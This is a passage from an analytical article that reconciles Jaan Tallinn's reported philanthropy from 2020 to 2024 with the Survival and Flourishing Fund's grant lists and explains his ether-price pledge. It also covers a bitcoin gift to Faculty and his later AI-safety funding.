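The simplest explanation is that he gave the rest directly. The $3,625,000 is 84% of $4.3 million, which is consistent with his statement that the money went "mostly" through SFF's rounds.

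Including money from SFF's own account, which began with Tallinn's money, gives a closer match in dollars, but this is probably a coincidence. Adding $650,000 from one round to his listed grants gives $4,275,000, which rounds to $4.3 million. But adding both rounds gives $4,925,000, and it's hard to see why he would count only one. Nearly all of his total would also have gone through SFF's rounds, which would make "mostly" an odd word to use.

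Timing could also explain the gap. In the last quarter of 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $1.09 million of grants from Tallinn, and he may have paid some of them in 2020. Some of the second-round money, due in December 2020, might also not have been paid until 2021. If he counted grants when he paid them, the late-2019 grants plus all but $415,000 of the 2020 grants would total exactly $4.3 million.

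The evidence is mixed on whether he dates grants by when they are decided or when they are paid. The delayed grants that Jaan Tallinn (2025) left out of his early-2025 count suggest that he uses the decision date, but his 2021 figures suggest otherwise. He wrote that his 2021 total included $1.9 million to four regranting bodies, among them the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. But SFF's 2021 rounds recommended $2.79 million of his money for those two funds alone, so at least $0.9 million of this was missing from his 2021 total. The largest of these grants, $1,417,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, came from the year's second round, so he may well have paid it in 2022 and counted it then.

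Any recommended grants that fell through would widen the gap, while any unlisted grants that Tallinn made despite a recommender's veto would narrow it.

Payments through BERI are a weaker candidate, because BERI was already giving up its role in his grantmaking and the list includes the $267,000 it received from him as an applicant.

The figures for later years help distinguish between these explanations. The table compares Tallinn's reported totals with the sums of his recommended grants in SFF's list, excluding other funders' shares.

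| Year | Reported by Tallinn | His grants in SFF's list | Listed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.3 million | $3.6 million | 84% |
| 2021 | $22 million | $18.4 million | 84% |
| 2022 | $23 million | $18.2 million | 79% |
| 2023 | $44 million | $29.7 million | 67% |
| 2024 | $51 million | $39.2 million | 77% |

The reported total is higher than the sum of the listed grants every year. Late payments can't explain this, because Tallinn's giving was growing. If he counted grants when he paid them, and paid them some time after they were recommended, his reported totals would tend to be lower than the listed sums.

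He must have been giving a good deal outside the listed rounds. Impetus Grants, a programme for research on ageing, was one of the four regranting bodies he named for 2021, but it doesn't appear in SFF's list. Even the 2024 share overstates how much went through the S-process, since $16.6 million of that year's listed money came through SFF's Initiative Committee, a separate channel. Without it, the listed share would be 44%.

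Direct gifts are therefore the most likely main explanation for 2020 too, though timing may also have contributed. This can't be confirmed from SFF's record alone. Finding the exact split would require matching each gift in that record against the donations on Tallinn's page.

### The bitcoins for Faculty

Tallinn is known to have made one direct gift in 2020, of 50 bitcoins to the AI company Faculty in March. If he counted it at the $316,000 Kahn reported, it accounts for nearly half the gap and leaves about $359,000 unexplained.

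There is a decent case for counting the donation to Faculty, since it was a gift rather than an investment and paid for work that Faculty did itself. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said the money had helped to hire several AI safety specialists. Their research aimed to make AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable for present-day uses such as medicine. Tallinn told Kahn that the same techniques might make it much safer to deploy "something that is smarter than us", for example by making its intentions easier to understand.

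Faculty is a business, but that doesn't rule out the gift either. SFF's 2024 list includes $500,000 from Tallinn to another company, Saturn Data, for prototypes of chips with built-in controls on their use.

Tallinn's investment company, Metaplanet, owned just under 9% of Faculty. A gift that raised Faculty's value would also have raised the value of his shares, so he might have preferred to leave it out of his philanthropy figures.

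The gift also shows that a recipient doesn't have to spend an endpoint grant in the year it arrives. Faculty sold about $144,000 of ether between March 2019 and March 2020 and kept most of the donated cryptocurrency. Its accountants recorded the coins as an intangible asset, so the accounts would show a large fall in price as a loss but wouldn't show a rise.

### What the pledge required in 2020

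Tallinn had promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price. If $4.3 million was twice that minimum, the minimum was about $2.15 million and the lowest price was about $107.

Market prices are consistent with this. Ether reached its 2020 low in the March crash, at roughly $90 to $110, depending on the exchange and on whether one uses the lowest trade or the daily close. At those prices, Tallinn's commitment was $1.8 million to $2.2 million. His "about 2x" fits the upper end, and at the lower end he gave about 2.4 times what he owed.

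The choice of price made a great difference that year:

| Ether price used for 2020 | Value of 20,000 ETH | $4.3 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, as implied by "about 2x": $107 | $2.15 million | 200% |
| Average: roughly $300 | $6 million | about 70% |
| Year-end: at least $718 | at least $14.4 million | at most 30% |

In his 2021 report, Tallinn listed $718.11 as the lowest ether price of that year, so ether was worth at least that much at the end of 2020. At that price, fewer than 6,000 ETH would have covered everything he reported giving in 2020. He would have fallen short of his pledge under any rule that used a price above $215.

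"Twice the minimum" is accurate, but the minimum was based on a price that lasted only briefly. An organisation that knew Tallinn held 20,000 ETH for charity would have learned little about his means from the $2.15 million commitment.

The rule is easier to defend in a falling market. At the start of 2022, when ether cost around $3,700, 20,000 ETH were worth about $74 million, but later that year they were worth only $19.9 million. Meeting a commitment fixed at the January price could have taken more than three times as many coins. However, Tallinn's commitment for 2021 was only about a fifth of what 20,000 ETH were worth at the end of that year.

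A low minimum also leaves time to find good uses for the money. Tallinn wrote in his 2021 report that if the price of ether held up, SFF's S-process alone couldn't handle the amount he would have to give. If the pledge had used the average price, he would have needed to find another $1.7 million of grants in 2020, almost as much as all three funders gave in that year's first round.

### From $4.3 million to $51 million

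Tallinn met the pledge in all five years, according to his own reports.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment | Reported endpoint grants | Grants ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $107 (implied) | about $2.15 million | $4.3 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
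| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | 1.2 |
| All five years | | about $102 million | about $144 million | 1.4 |

His giving rose about twelvefold between 2020 and 2024, but the commitment rose almost twentyfold, so the ratio of giving to commitment fell from about 2 to 1.2. It didn't fall steadily, because he nearly doubled his giving in 2023 while the lowest ether price rose by only a fifth. Even with the lower ratio, he exceeded the commitment by $9 million in 2024, more than twice the total he reported giving in 2020.

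Tallinn said that some of the $1.9 million to regranting bodies in his 2021 total probably didn't belong among endpoint grants. Without that $1.9 million, the total is $20.1 million, still 1.4 times the commitment. He also left out a substantial charitable project that was then ongoing, and said he might report it retroactively in a later year.

Tallinn's giving exceeded his pledge by the smallest margin in 2022. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports $23 million against a commitment of $19.9 million, a difference of $3.1 million. The commitment rose from 2021 even though ether's price collapsed during 2022, because the year's lowest price was still above the 2021 low.

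Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations had funded $44 million of endpoint grants that year. In its first round of 2023, SFF recommended $20.1 million in grants from him, more than his listed total for all of 2022.

The yearly totals differ slightly in what they include. The $23 million for 2022 includes administrative costs, and the $44 million for 2023 includes administrative costs and software development. Without these, the figures are $22.9 million and $43.2 million. For 2024, Tallinn reported $2 million of overhead and software in addition to the $51 million. The differences are too small to affect whether he met the pledge.

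The five-year total is dominated by the last two years, which account for about two-thirds of it. The 2020 grants make up only 3%.

### Giving since the pledge ended

Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended with 2024. He made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025, close to his total for all of 2020. By April, when he published his last pledge report, he had also promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round.

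A reader asked whether Tallinn had a plan for giving away the rest, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. He replied that he didn't, because his expectations about timing were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on. Another reader asked why a European gave so much in the United States. Tallinn said that the options were better there and that his early contacts still mattered, since nearly everyone who knew about AI safety when he became interested in it was in the San Francisco Bay Area or Oxford.

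The 2025 round was much larger than Tallinn's promised minimum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced recommendations in four categories that add up to $34.33 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. About $9.4 million of this was in matching pledges.

For the main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, far above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a funder. The listed grants come to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9 million in matching pledges, and about $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's contribution was almost the same as in 2025, so nearly all of the growth from 2025 came from Moskovitz.

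In a 2024 discussion of his 2023 report, Tallinn wrote that the most important thing was to slow down "the extinction race" quickly, to leave time for more deliberate measures. In 2026 SFF recommended $1,017,000 of his money for a group with a similar aim, PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.

He has also committed money to a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new systems. Tallinn will provide $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.
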